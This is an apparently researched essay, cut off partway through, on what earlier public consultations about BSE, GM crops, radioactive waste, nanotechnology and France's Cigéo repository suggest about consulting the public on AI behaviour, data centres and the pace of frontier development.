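# What public consultations on past contested technologies predict about public input on AI

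## What a public consultation is and how its record can inform AI decisions

A public consultation is any organised attempt by a decision-maker to learn the public's views before deciding. Since the 1970s, governments have held consultations on nuclear power and nuclear waste, genetically modified (GM) crops, gene splicing, nanotechnology and research on human embryos. These have ranged from open meetings and small panels of citizens to local votes and national referendums. Governments and companies have begun to consult people about artificial intelligence (AI), and the earlier consultations are the best available evidence of how these new ones are likely to turn out.

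The public has little direct say today over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training stronger ones. The companies that build the models decide what to train, how a model should behave and when to release it, and a few governments set some limits. The public could advise on four kinds of decision. The first is how models should behave, such as whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion. The second is how AI is used, for example in facial recognition by the police. The third is where to build data centres, which need land, power and water. The fourth is whether companies should slow or pause the training of stronger models. Past consultations are more relevant to some of these decisions than to others. A dispute over a data centre closely resembles one over a nuclear waste store, because both affect the people who live nearby.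 The older cases help less with chatbot behaviour, which isn't tied to a particular place.

### Why governments began to consult

In Britain the turning point was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which became an epidemic because cattle feed contained recycled animal protein. The government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, it announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) reported that over 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying. Officials had believed the risk was remote and had wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction, and the inquiry did not accuse the government of lying. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and concluded that the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

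In the same year, a House of Lords committee described a "crisis of trust" in science. Physics World reported at the time that the committee thought this a paradox, since people found science more interesting than ever. The committee wanted dialogue with the public but did not propose giving it a veto over research. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the committee's inquiry into science and society, reviewed its advice at a seminar three years later, which the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003) summarises. He said scientific institutions should be open by default and should listen to the public's values as well as explain themselves. He also warned that forbidding research until the public had expressly approved it would stifle science or drive it abroad.

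The Lords rejected the "deficit model", the belief that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it, so that better information will win their support. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, traces its first explicit statements to the fight over nuclear power in the 1970s. Scientists calculated that the risk of death from a power plant's routine emissions was smaller than the risk from driving a car, and concluded that opponents were afraid of something unreal. But many opponents were worried about waste that stays dangerous for a very long time, uranium mining, nuclear weapons, civil liberties, and how many more plants would follow the first. Facts about routine emissions did not address those worries. Wynne accepts that people, including scientists outside their own fields, are ignorant of much science, but he denies that this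 ignorance explains the opposition.

He also argues that institutions keep reviving the model in new forms after saying they have abandoned it. Instead of saying that the public lacks facts, officials say that it lacks trust, doesn't understand that science cannot promise zero risk, or has not heard about the benefits. In each version the fault lies with the public, and nobody has to ask whether the institution's own conduct caused the trouble. In Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*, experts complained that institutions were still ignoring the report's recommendations.

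Surveys give the deficit model some support, but mainly on attitudes to science in general. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and thinking well of science. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. But consultations usually concern one technology, and there the link is much less dependable. The 2008 paper cites British work in which better-informed people were less favourable to research on human embryos, and another study in which more knowledgeable people tended to hold strong views, both for and against agricultural biotechnology.

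With AI, the relation may even be reversed. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. They measured knowledge by the number of correct answers to 17 multiple-choice questions, according to a summary by GW TAI, a group at George Washington University. Receptivity mainly meant willingness to let AI do various tasks, which is quite different from a view on regulation. Still, organisers have little reason to expect that informing people about AI will make them support it.

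Wynne calls it a "creation myth" that the public trusted scientists until the BSE crisis of 1996, and points to plenty of open mistrust before then. Consultation also predates BSE, although the crisis explains why the British state took it up so energetically around 2000. Cass (2006), in *Participatory-Deliberative Engagement*, notes that several histories begin with Canada's Berger Commission, which examined a proposed pipeline through the Mackenzie valley in the mid-1970s. The commission sought out the views of indigenous people, whereas the usual practice was to publish a proposal and wait for replies.

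### The main forms

The researchers Rowe and Frewer have listed more than 100 ways of involving the public. The main ones differ in who may take part, whether participants deliberate (weigh evidence and arguments together before reaching a view), and whether the result binds the decision-maker. Cass points out that public participation and deliberation don't always go together. For example, a referendum involves everybody but doesn't require discussion, while experts at a round table deliberate without the public.

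| Form | Who may take part | Do they deliberate? | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call (public meetings, written comments, online forms) | Anyone, so participants select themselves | Little, and only at meetings | No |
| Citizens' panel (citizens' jury, consensus conference, citizens' assembly) | A small group of lay people, recruited to reflect the population, often by lottery | Yes, after hearing evidence | Rarely; the panel advises |
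| Deliberative poll | A random sample, which answers the same survey before and after | Yes, between the two surveys | Rarely |
| Local consent | Residents of a place that volunteers to host a facility, or their council | Varies | Yes, while the community keeps its right to withdraw |
| Referendum | All eligible voters | Not as part of the procedure | Depends on the country's law |

A 1999 British citizens' panel on radioactive waste illustrates the second form. An independent charity, UK CEED, chose sixteen people from across the country and briefed them. The panel members then picked the witnesses, questioned them in public, wrote a report and presented it to policy-makers. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology records that interested parties took far longer than planned to agree on the briefing material, and that panel members were annoyed because witnesses had not disclosed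 the extent of their ties to industry or campaign groups before the hearing.

A consultation's form alone determines less than the table may suggest. Much depends on its mandate: what the organiser asks, which options are open, and what it promises to do with the answer. For example, asking sixteen people where to store waste is different from asking them whether to keep producing it.

### How to judge a consultation

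Advocates expect consultation to bring better decisions, less resistance, more trust and some learning on both sides. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) found little empirical evidence for these benefits, largely because so few people had tested for them. Some critics expect consultation to do harm. At the 2003 seminar, Bill Durodié of King's College London argued that public dialogue patronises people, politicises decisions and lets the authorities deflect blame.

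To test such claims one first has to say what success would be. In 2000 Rowe and Frewer drew nine criteria from the existing literature. Suppose a health ministry asks the public whether hospitals may use an AI system to set the order in which patients see a doctor. The criteria would then come to this:

- Representativeness: participants are a broadly representative sample of the affected public. The room contains elderly and chronically ill people, and not mainly software engineers.
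- Independence: the organisers run the process without bias. The firm that sells the system does not write the briefing papers.
- Early involvement: the public comes in as soon as value judgements matter. The ministry asks before it signs a contract.
- Influence: the result has a genuine effect on policy. The ministry exempts children's wards because of what participants said.
- Transparency: the public can see what is happening and how decisions come about. The ministry publishes how it chose the participants and what it will do with their report.
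- Resource accessibility: participants have what the job requires. They get time to read, and can question a doctor who has used the system.
- Task definition: the nature and scope of the job are clear. Participants know whether they are judging this one product or AI in medicine generally.
- Structured decision making: the procedure has a sound way of reaching and displaying conclusions. The final report sets out the minority's reasons too.
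- Cost-effectiveness: the exercise is in some sense worth its price. The ministry does not convene a national assembly to settle the wording of a leaflet.

The first five concern whether participants will accept the exercise as fair, and the other four concern whether the organisers have designed it well. An exercise can do well on one set and badly on the other.

Rowe and colleagues applied the list to *GM Nation?*, the British government's 2003 public debate on GM crops. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the problems they had. The organisers had not written down what they were trying to achieve, and they finished a list of aims partly because the evaluators pressed them for one. The evaluators received it only after the first workshop was over. Several of the aims could not be measured anyway, such as running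 a debate that was "innovative".

There was also no control group. Nobody can take the same decision both with and without a consultation and compare the resulting policies, so evaluators struggle to separate what a consultation caused from what would have happened anyway. Rowe and colleagues note that other events and outside pressure on ministers could also explain the policy that follows. They had no control over the process they were studying, either. The contractors kept them out of one sensitive workshop, and the organisers allowed only a short questionnaire at the meetings. Participants took a longer one home to return by post, and fewer of them completed it.

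It is also hard to decide when to end an evaluation, because a government may respond to a consultation months or years after it closes, but sponsors want a verdict quickly. The organisers of *GM Nation?* published their report ten weeks after the debate ended, under pressure from ministers. The evaluators did not publish a substantial assessment until the following February, and were still analysing their data after that. They judged mainly the process, on the reasonable assumption that a well-run exercise is more likely to have good results. Even this limited evaluation cost about £175,000, which they estimated was 15 to 20 per cent of the likely true cost of the debate, and the organisers had no budget for it.

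Asking the participants does not solve these problems. Over 70 per cent of those who answered a questionnaire at the main public meetings agreed that they knew what they were supposed to be doing. The evaluators' observers judged this less favourably because nobody stated the objectives of the debate at any meeting. Rowe and colleagues wonder whether participants can fairly comment on what is missing. Participants also cared about matters outside the nine criteria, above all whether they had learned anything and whether the organisers had publicised the event.

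### What past cases can predict

Researchers have carefully studied perhaps a few dozen consultations on contested technologies, which is too few to yield probabilities. Estimating the chance that a citizens' panel on AI will change a law would require a full list of comparable panels and their results, and no such list exists. The cases are also not independent, because organisers copy each other's designs and a single shock can lead to several consultations, as BSE led to many of those in Britain.

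The cases can support a weaker kind of prediction, that some outcome tends to occur under particular conditions for an identifiable reason. For example, open meetings on a heated subject attract people who already feel strongly, because attending takes an evening and indifferent people stay at home. That reason does not depend on the technology, so the pattern should hold for AI. Patterns that depend on a feature of the older technology, or that appear in only one country, deserve less confidence. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on nuclear secrecy, gene splicing and the polygraph as precedents for AI, similarly argues that no single case is a perfect analogy, but that comparing several can help identify realistic options.

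Famous cases can mislead because writers simplify them in retelling and neglect lesser-known ones. Commentators still cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for gene-splicing experiments, as the model of scientists governing themselves. Issues in Science and Technology describes the meeting as a small part of a much longer negotiation that came to include city governments and residents. This fuller history suggests that expert self-restraint was not enough, but anyone who used the short version as a precedent for AI would conclude that it was.

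The other problem is that organisers often evaluate their own consultations. Rowe and colleagues found that evaluators were frequently the people who had run the exercise, and that they tended to cover only what seemed to have gone well. Some practitioners count holding a consultation as a success in itself, which leaves nothing to evaluate. The 1999 panel on radioactive waste, for example, has a good reputation. Speakers at the 2003 seminar said that most observers thought it a success and that it had made an important impact on policy. They may well be right, but they were a representative of the charity that had run the panel and two of the panel's own members.

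## When the public is asked and what is still undecided

A consultation can influence only what is still undecided, so its timing matters as much as its design. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, firms have built factories, people have formed habits and other industries depend on the technology, so any change is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of the centre, but few residents could have warned it about traffic jams and smog. Collingridge expected forecasts to fail often, and advised governments to favour choices that stay easy to reverse.

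People consulted early may not be able to picture the technology, but if the consultation comes late, they may be asked to approve something they cannot stop. Britain's 2003 GM debate came late, after campaigners, companies and newspapers had been fighting over GM food for years.

### Upstream engagement and nanotechnology

Britain responded, from about 2004, by consulting the public much earlier. In *Perceptions and Public Policy*, Pidgeon (2004) defined "upstream engagement" as dialogue among affected parties about a potentially controversial risk, held before research and development has produced significant applications or a public dispute. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, looked like the ideal candidate because few products existed and scientists wanted to avoid another dispute like the one over GM crops.

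The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering surveyed 1,005 people in January 2004. Only 19 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and could give any definition of it. Most people therefore knew too little about it to judge it, which is the early side of the dilemma. Of those who could define it, 68 per cent thought it would improve life over the next 20 years and 4 per cent thought it would make things worse.

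People had more to say at workshops the two academies had also held the month before. Participants liked the possible benefits, but they worried about long-term uncertainties, about meddling with the building blocks of nature, and about who could be trusted to control the technology. People can apparently judge the institutions in charge of a technology before they can judge its products. Those judgments can help a government design a regulator, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to license a particular sunscreen. Pidgeon supported early engagement but warned that it presented "significant challenges". He also asked how ministers should choose when public debate, science and economics support different decisions.

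A public consultation held before most people know about a technology may still come after major investments have been decided. In Grenoble, French public bodies put €193 million into Minatec, a nanotechnology research complex, between 2002 and 2005, and held no public debate before the main decisions. Most people had never heard of nanotechnology at that time and knew too little to judge it, but it was already too late for them to influence a large part of the spending.

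### An open mandate: the committee on radioactive waste

The UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) began work in November 2003 with an unusually open mandate because an earlier plan had collapsed. Ministers asked it to review all the options and recommend one, or a combination, that would protect people and inspire public confidence. Warren and Morley, in *Stakeholder Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management in the UK*, describe how Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, had chosen Sellafield in north-west England for the earlier plan with little openness about its reasons. Critics called this method "decide, announce, defend". The county council refused permission for an underground laboratory there, and the government upheld the refusal in 1997.

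Nuclear Engineering International, in a hostile article written about halfway through, put the committee's budget at £4,887,000. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes four rounds of engagement:

| Round | What the committee asked about | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 to January 2005 | The amount of waste, a long list of options, and criteria for striking options out | The committee added a criterion against sending waste abroad if Britain could deal with it |
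| April to June 2005 | A proposed shortlist, and criteria for comparing what was on it | The committee added variants, such as stores close to where the waste already is, and did its scoring in public |
| October 2005 to February 2006 | How much each criterion should count, and which option people preferred | Members used the answers when they weighted the criteria |
| May 2006 | Draft recommendations | The great majority of participants supported them |

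About 5,000 people took part. They included 1,305 school students and four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 members, which met three times and spent a day questioning specialists. The committee also sent out a discussion guide, and 568 groups, such as church groups and women's institutes, returned answers.

The long list had 15 entries, including firing the waste into space and burying it in ice sheets. The committee dropped treatment methods, such as incineration, because they left something to dispose of afterwards. It rejected other options because they had no proof of concept, would break treaties or would put too great a burden on future generations. It kept four options: long-term interim storage, geological disposal, "phased" geological disposal in a repository that stays open for up to about 300 years, and shallow burial for waste from dismantled reactors.

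The committee divided these into 14 variants. About 70 specialists then scored the options against 27 criteria, such as safety and cost. Multi-criteria decision analysis combined the scores, weighting each criterion by its importance. For example, an option that is cheap but leaves work for later generations does well if cost has a high weight and badly if fairness to those generations does. Members also compared the options as wholes, without the arithmetic. *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) quotes the independent evaluators, who judged that this second comparison had more effect on the outcome.

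In July 2006 CoRWM recommended burying the waste 200 to 1,000 metres underground, with secure storage until a repository was ready. It also said that hosting the repository should be voluntary and that communities should be able to withdraw up to a set point. The citizens' panels had clearly favoured geological disposal and the school students had backed it almost unanimously, although a minority of the organised interests preferred continued storage. Many participants strongly supported a repository that would stay open for centuries, but the committee's members unanimously preferred to close it as soon as practicable, which would still take at least a hundred years.

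Critics attacked the process from opposite sides. Some thought it much too open. Nuclear Engineering International complained that the committee, CoRWM, was still considering disposal in space halfway through its term, and reported that a House of Lords committee had "no confidence" in its members' technical ability. One scientific member was suspended and another stepped aside. The Royal Society's *The long-term management of radioactive waste* urged CoRWM to engage scientists more effectively. After the draft recommendations appeared, the Royal Society's *CoRWM* (2006) welcomed the choice of geological disposal but asked for a fuller scientific rationale. The magazine also mocked the attendance, which averaged 14 at open meetings and eight at discussion groups. Attendance at the open meetings was poor, but the discussion group figure doesn't indicate apathy, because CoRWM had recruited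 exactly eight people for each group.

Others thought the process was less open than it looked. In *Disposing of Britain's Nuclear Waste*, Wallis (2008) argues that CoRWM assumed from the start that geological disposal would work, and framed the options against storage combined with continuing research. The committee did consider storage, which accounted for six of the 14 variants. But ministers had preferred a deep repository since 1990, and after nearly three years the committee arrived at the same method. The evaluators worried that CoRWM had finished its shortlist before most of the reports on the public's views were ready, which could give participants the impression that members had made up their minds without them.

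Warren, who sat on CoRWM, and Morley give two reasons for the committee's success. It discussed methods of disposal without naming sites, and dealt only with waste that already existed or that existing plants were bound to produce. CoRWM took no position on new reactors and argued that deciding to create more waste would raise different political and ethical questions. Nobody could say "no" to waste that was already in storage, so people on both sides of the nuclear argument could work on the same problem. The committee's openness therefore depended partly on leaving out the question of new reactors, which divided them most.

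### Closed mandates: British reactors and French nanotechnology

While CoRWM worked, the government was reconsidering whether to support new nuclear power stations. In 2003 it had declined to support them and promised full public consultation before any change of policy. It consulted on energy in 2006 and announced on 11 July that it now supported new stations. Greenpeace, which had responded to the consultation, took the government to court and won in February 2007.

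Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), published by the chambers of one of Greenpeace's barristers, summarises the judge's reasons. The consultation document read like a paper on the issues and did not indicate that this was people's chance to comment on the decision itself. It contained no proposals and too little information for an intelligent answer. It also misled readers about CoRWM's position on waste, and the committee's draft report came out two weeks after the consultation closed. According to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'*, information about the cost of new reactors was missing until it was too late to comment.

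The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* records that the court declared the decision unlawful but did not quash it. Modern Power Systems' *High court set back to UK nuclear plans* quotes the department's reply that the judgment concerned "the process of consultation, not the principle of nuclear power". The department consulted again in 2007. Greenpeace and other environmental groups walked out of that consultation too, and in January 2008 the government approved new reactors. A court cannot make ministers undecided, even when it can make them consult properly.

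In France, seven ministries commissioned the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP) to run a national debate on the development and regulation of nanotechnology from October 2009 to February 2010. The CNDP is an independent public body that organises debates on large projects and takes no position on them. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s'engage* reports that the organisers planned 17 public meetings and hoped for 10,000 to 15,000 participants. The debate drew 3,216. Protesters disrupted several meetings, fewer than ten produced a real exchange, and the last ones took place online.

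Pièces et Main d'œuvre, a group of activists from Grenoble, led the campaign against the debate. Its *Aujourd'hui le nanomonde* carried the slogan "Participer, c'est accepter" (to take part is to accept). The group also complained that the organisers had drawn up a list of 147 questions in advance and ruled out subjects such as synthetic biology. The formal mandate was fairly open, covering the general options for developing and regulating the technology, but the activists judged it by what the state had already built in their own city. A government speaker in the Assemblée nationale blamed a few troublemakers and called the disruption a denial of democracy. The CNDP's chairman insisted that the debate had taken place, and the organisers argued that the press coverage had made a little-known subject public, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La balle dans le camp de l'État*.

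### Cigéo, from the blocked meetings of 2013 to the inquiry of 2026

Cigéo is a planned repository for France's most radioactive waste, about 500 metres underground near the village of Bure in the north-east. In 2006 Parliament chose deep disposal and required a public debate before Andra, the national waste agency, could apply to build, so the debate would come after the method had been chosen.

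CNDP's *Bilan du débat public* (2014) gives the organisers' account of what followed. Forty-four associations, including Greenpeace, asked the president to postpone the debate until the country had settled its energy policy. Many were already angry because they believed Parliament had ignored the conclusion of an earlier debate, in 2005 and 2006, that France should study long-term storage near the surface alongside deep disposal. Experts and campaigners called the new debate a "débat bidon", a sham debate, because the project itself no longer seemed open to question. About a hundred demonstrators stopped the first meeting, at Bure on 23 May 2013. At Bar-le-Duc on 17 June, about 150 people stopped a Green politician from speaking as she explained why she opposed the project.

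The CNDP extended the debate by two months and moved much of it online. It held nine internet debates between Andra and independent experts, which drew 9,337 connections, live or later, far more people than the public meetings could have had room for. It also convened a panel of 17 citizens, nearly half of them from the two departments around the site. The panel trained for two weekends, questioned 26 speakers on a third, and wrote an opinion.

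The public could not stop Cigéo, but the debate did affect its pace and stages. *Commission nationale du déni du public*, a sceptical text by Pièces et Main d'œuvre, reports that Andra agreed to a pilot phase before full operation, and that the CNDP was pleased to see calls for a slower timetable heeded.

A formal public inquiry on Andra's application to build Cigéo ran from May to July 2026 and received 3,166 contributions. The inquiry's five commissioners gave a favourable opinion and said the project enjoyed "undeniable democratic and legal legitimacy", according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). They asked for stronger parliamentary oversight of the pilot phase and regular reviews of whether the waste could still be retrieved. By then the state had raised its estimate of the industrial cost from €25 billion to €33.36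 billion. In September, Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) called the inquiry an essential step towards possible government authorisation. If the government authorises the project, the first waste will arrive around 2050, nearly 60 years after the 1991 law that nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026) gives as its start.

### Do people boycott a consultation that cannot end in "no"?

The British reactor case and the two French debates give some support to the claim that people boycott or discredit a consultation in which "no" is not a possible answer, but the claim is too broad as stated.

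Most of the public did not boycott the debate. In a poll the CNDP commissioned in the two departments around Bure after the first meetings had failed, 68 per cent of people thought the debate useful and 83 per cent thought opponents should take part. Many people used the debate to oppose the project. The most common subject of the opinions posted on the debate's website was whether to build Cigéo at all, although the law appeared to have settled that question. Organised opponents stayed away or blocked the doors. They had a reason to do so that the average resident lacked, because their presence would have made the debate look fair and they expected nothing in return.

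Some closed consultations also pass fairly quietly. In 2019 France held a debate on its national plan for radioactive waste. The choice of deep disposal still stood and the old conflict continued, but opponents disrupted only a few sessions, fewer than the organisers had feared (CNDP, 2019). The plan included many smaller choices, which gave critics more to argue for than a single project did. The Cigéo inquiry of 2026 drew thousands of contributions even though the site had been fixed for decades. Part of the difference may also be that protesters can block a village hall much more easily than they can stop people from sending written comments.

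Opponents may refuse to take part even when they can answer "no" to the question being asked, if they care about a larger one. A participant in Espejo's study reported that Friends of the Earth in Spain refused to join debates on waste as long as the government would not give up nuclear energy. CoRWM's evaluators noted that some critical experts stayed away even from its process, perhaps because they found it too narrow. A group that believes taking part implies acceptance will reject even an open mandate.

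Consultations that fail publicly also get more attention than uneventful ones. Governments regularly ask the public how to carry out a decision they have already made and meet little protest, so these cases cannot show that consulting people after the decision usually leads to boycotts.

A handful of cases in two countries, nearly all about nuclear power, support a narrower prediction. Opponents are likely to boycott, disrupt or sue over a consultation when they are already organised and the government presents the debate as open despite having visibly committed itself to what they want to stop. Their reason for staying away is not specific to nuclear power, so it should apply to AI as well.

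### What is still open in AI

Both sides of Collingridge's dilemma apply to AI. Many people use chatbots, so they know far more about AI than the British public of 2004 knew about nanotechnology, and they can judge existing models fairly well. But decisions about frontier AI concern models that do not exist yet. People can hardly judge those models, and even the developers cannot fully foresee what they will do. Meanwhile, companies have already committed enormous sums to chips and data centres.

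Decisions about how models behave are the most open of the four kinds that the public might advise on. A company can change a chatbot's instructions, or train it further, at a small fraction of the cost of building it, so a consultation can still lead the company to rule out a behaviour, such as taking sides on abortion. Decisions about use vary more in how open they are. A police force that has not bought facial recognition can still decline it, but a school's pupils have probably already used chatbots. A data centre can still be refused until the authorities approve it and construction starts.

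The pace of frontier AI is harder to classify. Each large training run is a new decision, which in principle a company could delay or a government could forbid. In practice, the money already spent and the fear of falling behind rivals weigh against saying no, much as the Grenoble laboratories did. Some past decisions also cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone may have copied them.

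Several governments have consulted on AI without asking the public how fast it should advance. In 2025 the White House asked which policies would keep the United States dominant in AI and spare companies burdensome rules. The White House took the race for granted, but still received more than 10,000 comments. In October 2025 Canada gave people 30 days to comment on a national AI strategy. It asked about safety and public trust, but also where AI adoption had the most potential and how to speed it up. Civil-society groups that objected set up their own "People's Consultation on AI" in January 2026. The American response again suggests that people will often answer a question that treats the main issue as settled, while the Canadian response resembles the walkouts over British reactors.

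The timing problem is worse for AI because a company can release several generations of models in the two years and eight months that CoRWM needed. A consultation of that length about one model would report after the model was obsolete. It would be better to ask about conditions for all future releases, such as which test results should stop one, because those would still be undecided when the consultation reported.

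CoRWM considered old waste separately from new reactors. This suggests that an organiser might keep both supporters and opponents of AI involved by asking about models already in use and leaving the building of stronger ones to a separate process. The committee warned that its advice on existing waste should not be taken as approval of new reactors, and the government announced its support for them in the same month that the committee reported. A company that consults people on how its chatbot should behave could likewise present their help as consent to build the next one.

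## Who takes part: the British GM debate of 2003 and open calls on AI

Even a government that asks the right question at the right time can be misled if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. The best-documented example is *GM Nation?*, the British debate of 2003 on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and the organisers also recruited small groups of ordinary people to study the subject. As soon as the debate ended, researchers put many of the same questions to a cross-section of the public, which allowed a comparison that is possible for few open calls.

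### How the debate came about

In 1999 the British government set up large field trials of GM crops, known as the farm-scale evaluations. The crops could survive a weedkiller that kills most other plants, and the trials tested whether growing them harmed farmland wildlife. The industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the results were known, according to The Ecologist's *Debate, What Debate?*.

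Two years later the government's advisers on GM farming, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, published the report *Crops on Trial*. The Independent's *Advisers warn GM trials are inadequate* reported that the commission thought the trials alone could not justify commercial planting and that ministers should also consider ethical and other questions. The commission called for a public debate with meetings around the country. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in 2002 and added two expert studies, one of the science and one of the economic costs and benefits. An independent board with members from both sides of the GM argument oversaw the debate, and a government agency, the Central Office of Information, did most of the daily work.

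Eleven advisers who were helping to set up the debate called its initial budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that the public might see the exercise as public relations, as Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?*. The budget rose to £500,000. Many people still thought this was too little, although the government disagreed, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The true cost was probably higher. The official evaluators estimated it at roughly £0.9 million to £1.2 million.

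The timetable was just as contentious. The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, but the farm trial results came out only in October. In Green Lib Dems' *GM Public Debate Was a Fig Leaf* (2003), the Liberal Democrat spokesman Andrew George complained that the government had asked for people's opinions before they could see the evidence. He wanted the debate run again.

### Six weeks in the summer of 2003

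Preparations had begun the previous November with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, each lasting about three hours. Eight were for members of the public who had taken no part in the GM dispute, and the ninth was for people who had. The organisers wanted to learn how ordinary people understood the subject before writing the booklet and the questionnaire. Participants talked about choice, trust, uncertainty and their need for information, and the organisers used these discussions to develop the questionnaire's 13 agree-or-disagree questions.

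The open meetings came in three tiers. Six national meetings with professional facilitators drew about 1,000 people, and councils or large organisations hosted about 40 more meetings. Local groups organised the rest. The contractors put their number at more than 600, based on groups' stated plans, but nobody confirmed how many took place. The organisers estimated total attendance at about 20,000.

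The debate's website had about 24,000 visitors. People returned 36,553 questionnaires, roughly half on paper and half online. According to the official report, which the campaign site GMWatch reproduces at length in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), only 23 per cent of respondents said they had attended a meeting, and 22 per cent had done nothing except fill in the questionnaire.

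Alongside the open debate, the organisers recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the GM dispute, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex and similar characteristics. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks learning about GM on their own, and met again. The organisers called these groups "narrow but deep" because few people took part, but each spent much longer on the subject than someone at a public meeting could.

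These numbers were large for a British consultation. But in the survey that followed, 71 per cent of people had never heard of the debate and another 13 per cent had heard of it but knew nothing about it. A committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003). The MPs thought it had failed to engage many people who didn't already hold views about GM, and blamed the government's limits on time and money, according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004). The debate's evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, called it innovative but found serious flaws in its design and execution. They attributed some of these to the budget, the schedule and political pressure, and others to a lack of people who knew how to design such an exercise.

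### Two measures of public opinion

In September 2003 the organisers reported that people were generally uneasy about GM, that few wanted early commercial growing, and that many distrusted the government and multinational companies. Newspapers focused on the questionnaires. One reported in its headline that nine out of ten people had voted no to GM crops, although there had been no referendum.

For the survey, the market research firm MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes between 19 July and 12 September 2003, using quotas to match the British population. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Most of the remaining 11 or 12 per cent didn't know. Answers to the questionnaires were far more hostile, though the question was somewhat different. Asked in what circumstances GM crops would be acceptable in Britain,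 54 per cent of respondents said they never wanted to see them grown, and only 2 per cent would accept them whatever the circumstances.

Because those two questions differ, the items that appeared in nearly the same words on both lists are a better test:

| Statement | Agreed on the questionnaires | Agreed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
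| GM is driven more by profit than by the public interest | 93% | 75% |
| GM crops could harm the environment | 91% | 63% |
| GM crops could provide cheaper food | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could mean less use of pesticides and fertilisers | 14% | 44% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| I would be happy to eat GM food | 8% | 28% |

Both groups worried about the risks and differed mainly over the benefits. More than half of survey respondents thought GM crops could help poor countries, compared with barely one in eight of those who filled in the questionnaire.

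The format of the questions may explain part of the gap on risks. The survey let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", and the questionnaire did not. Without that option, some undecided people would probably have agreed that GM crops could harm the environment. The format can't explain the gap on benefits, because removing a middle option gives people no reason to stop agreeing.

In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) concluded that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion. They described that opinion as fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. In the survey, 56 per cent of people said they had mixed feelings about GM food. The evaluators therefore thought outright opposition was probably lower than the debate's findings suggested.

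Opposition also seems to have been falling. Ipsos lists earlier polls in which 56 per cent of people opposed GM food in February 2003 and 46 per cent in June, compared with 36 per cent later that summer. Support hardly changed, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25 to 39 per cent. Since most people had never heard of *GM Nation?*, the debate is unlikely to have caused the change. The polls also differed in length and in their other questions, which can affect the answers.

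Still, the open-call questionnaires reflected unease and distrust that extended beyond activists, although they exaggerated how many people had made up their minds. In the survey, 40 per cent of people called GM food a bad thing and 14 per cent a good thing. Nearly half distrusted the government to tell the truth about it, and about 80 per cent wanted regulators independent of government and of industry. Only 19 per cent were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately, and on the questionnaires 7 per cent thought that anyone was regulating GM crops carefully.

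In 2003, 79 per cent wanted regulators separate from government, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. The Iraq war and the death of the government scientist David Kelly had happened in between, and the researchers suspected that the rise reflected a wider disillusionment with ministers. Responses to a consultation on AI could easily reflect feelings about a government or a billionaire in the same way.

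Taylor-Gooby found in *Social Divisions of Trust* that scepticism reduced trust among more privileged people, but that scepticism and trust went together among working-class and less educated people. If more privileged people dominate an open call, officials may learn little about how others decide whom to trust.

### Why a large number of answers did not help

It seems natural to trust 36,553 answers more than 1,363. If the 36,553 people had been chosen at random, the result would almost always have been within about half a percentage point of the truth. But they chose themselves, and in 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed how much difference this makes. He wrote the error in an average as a product of three quantities:

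error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which measures how widely views are spread. The correlation between people's opinions and whether they answer is r. It is zero if people who agree with a statement are as likely to answer as people who don't, and positive if they are more likely to.

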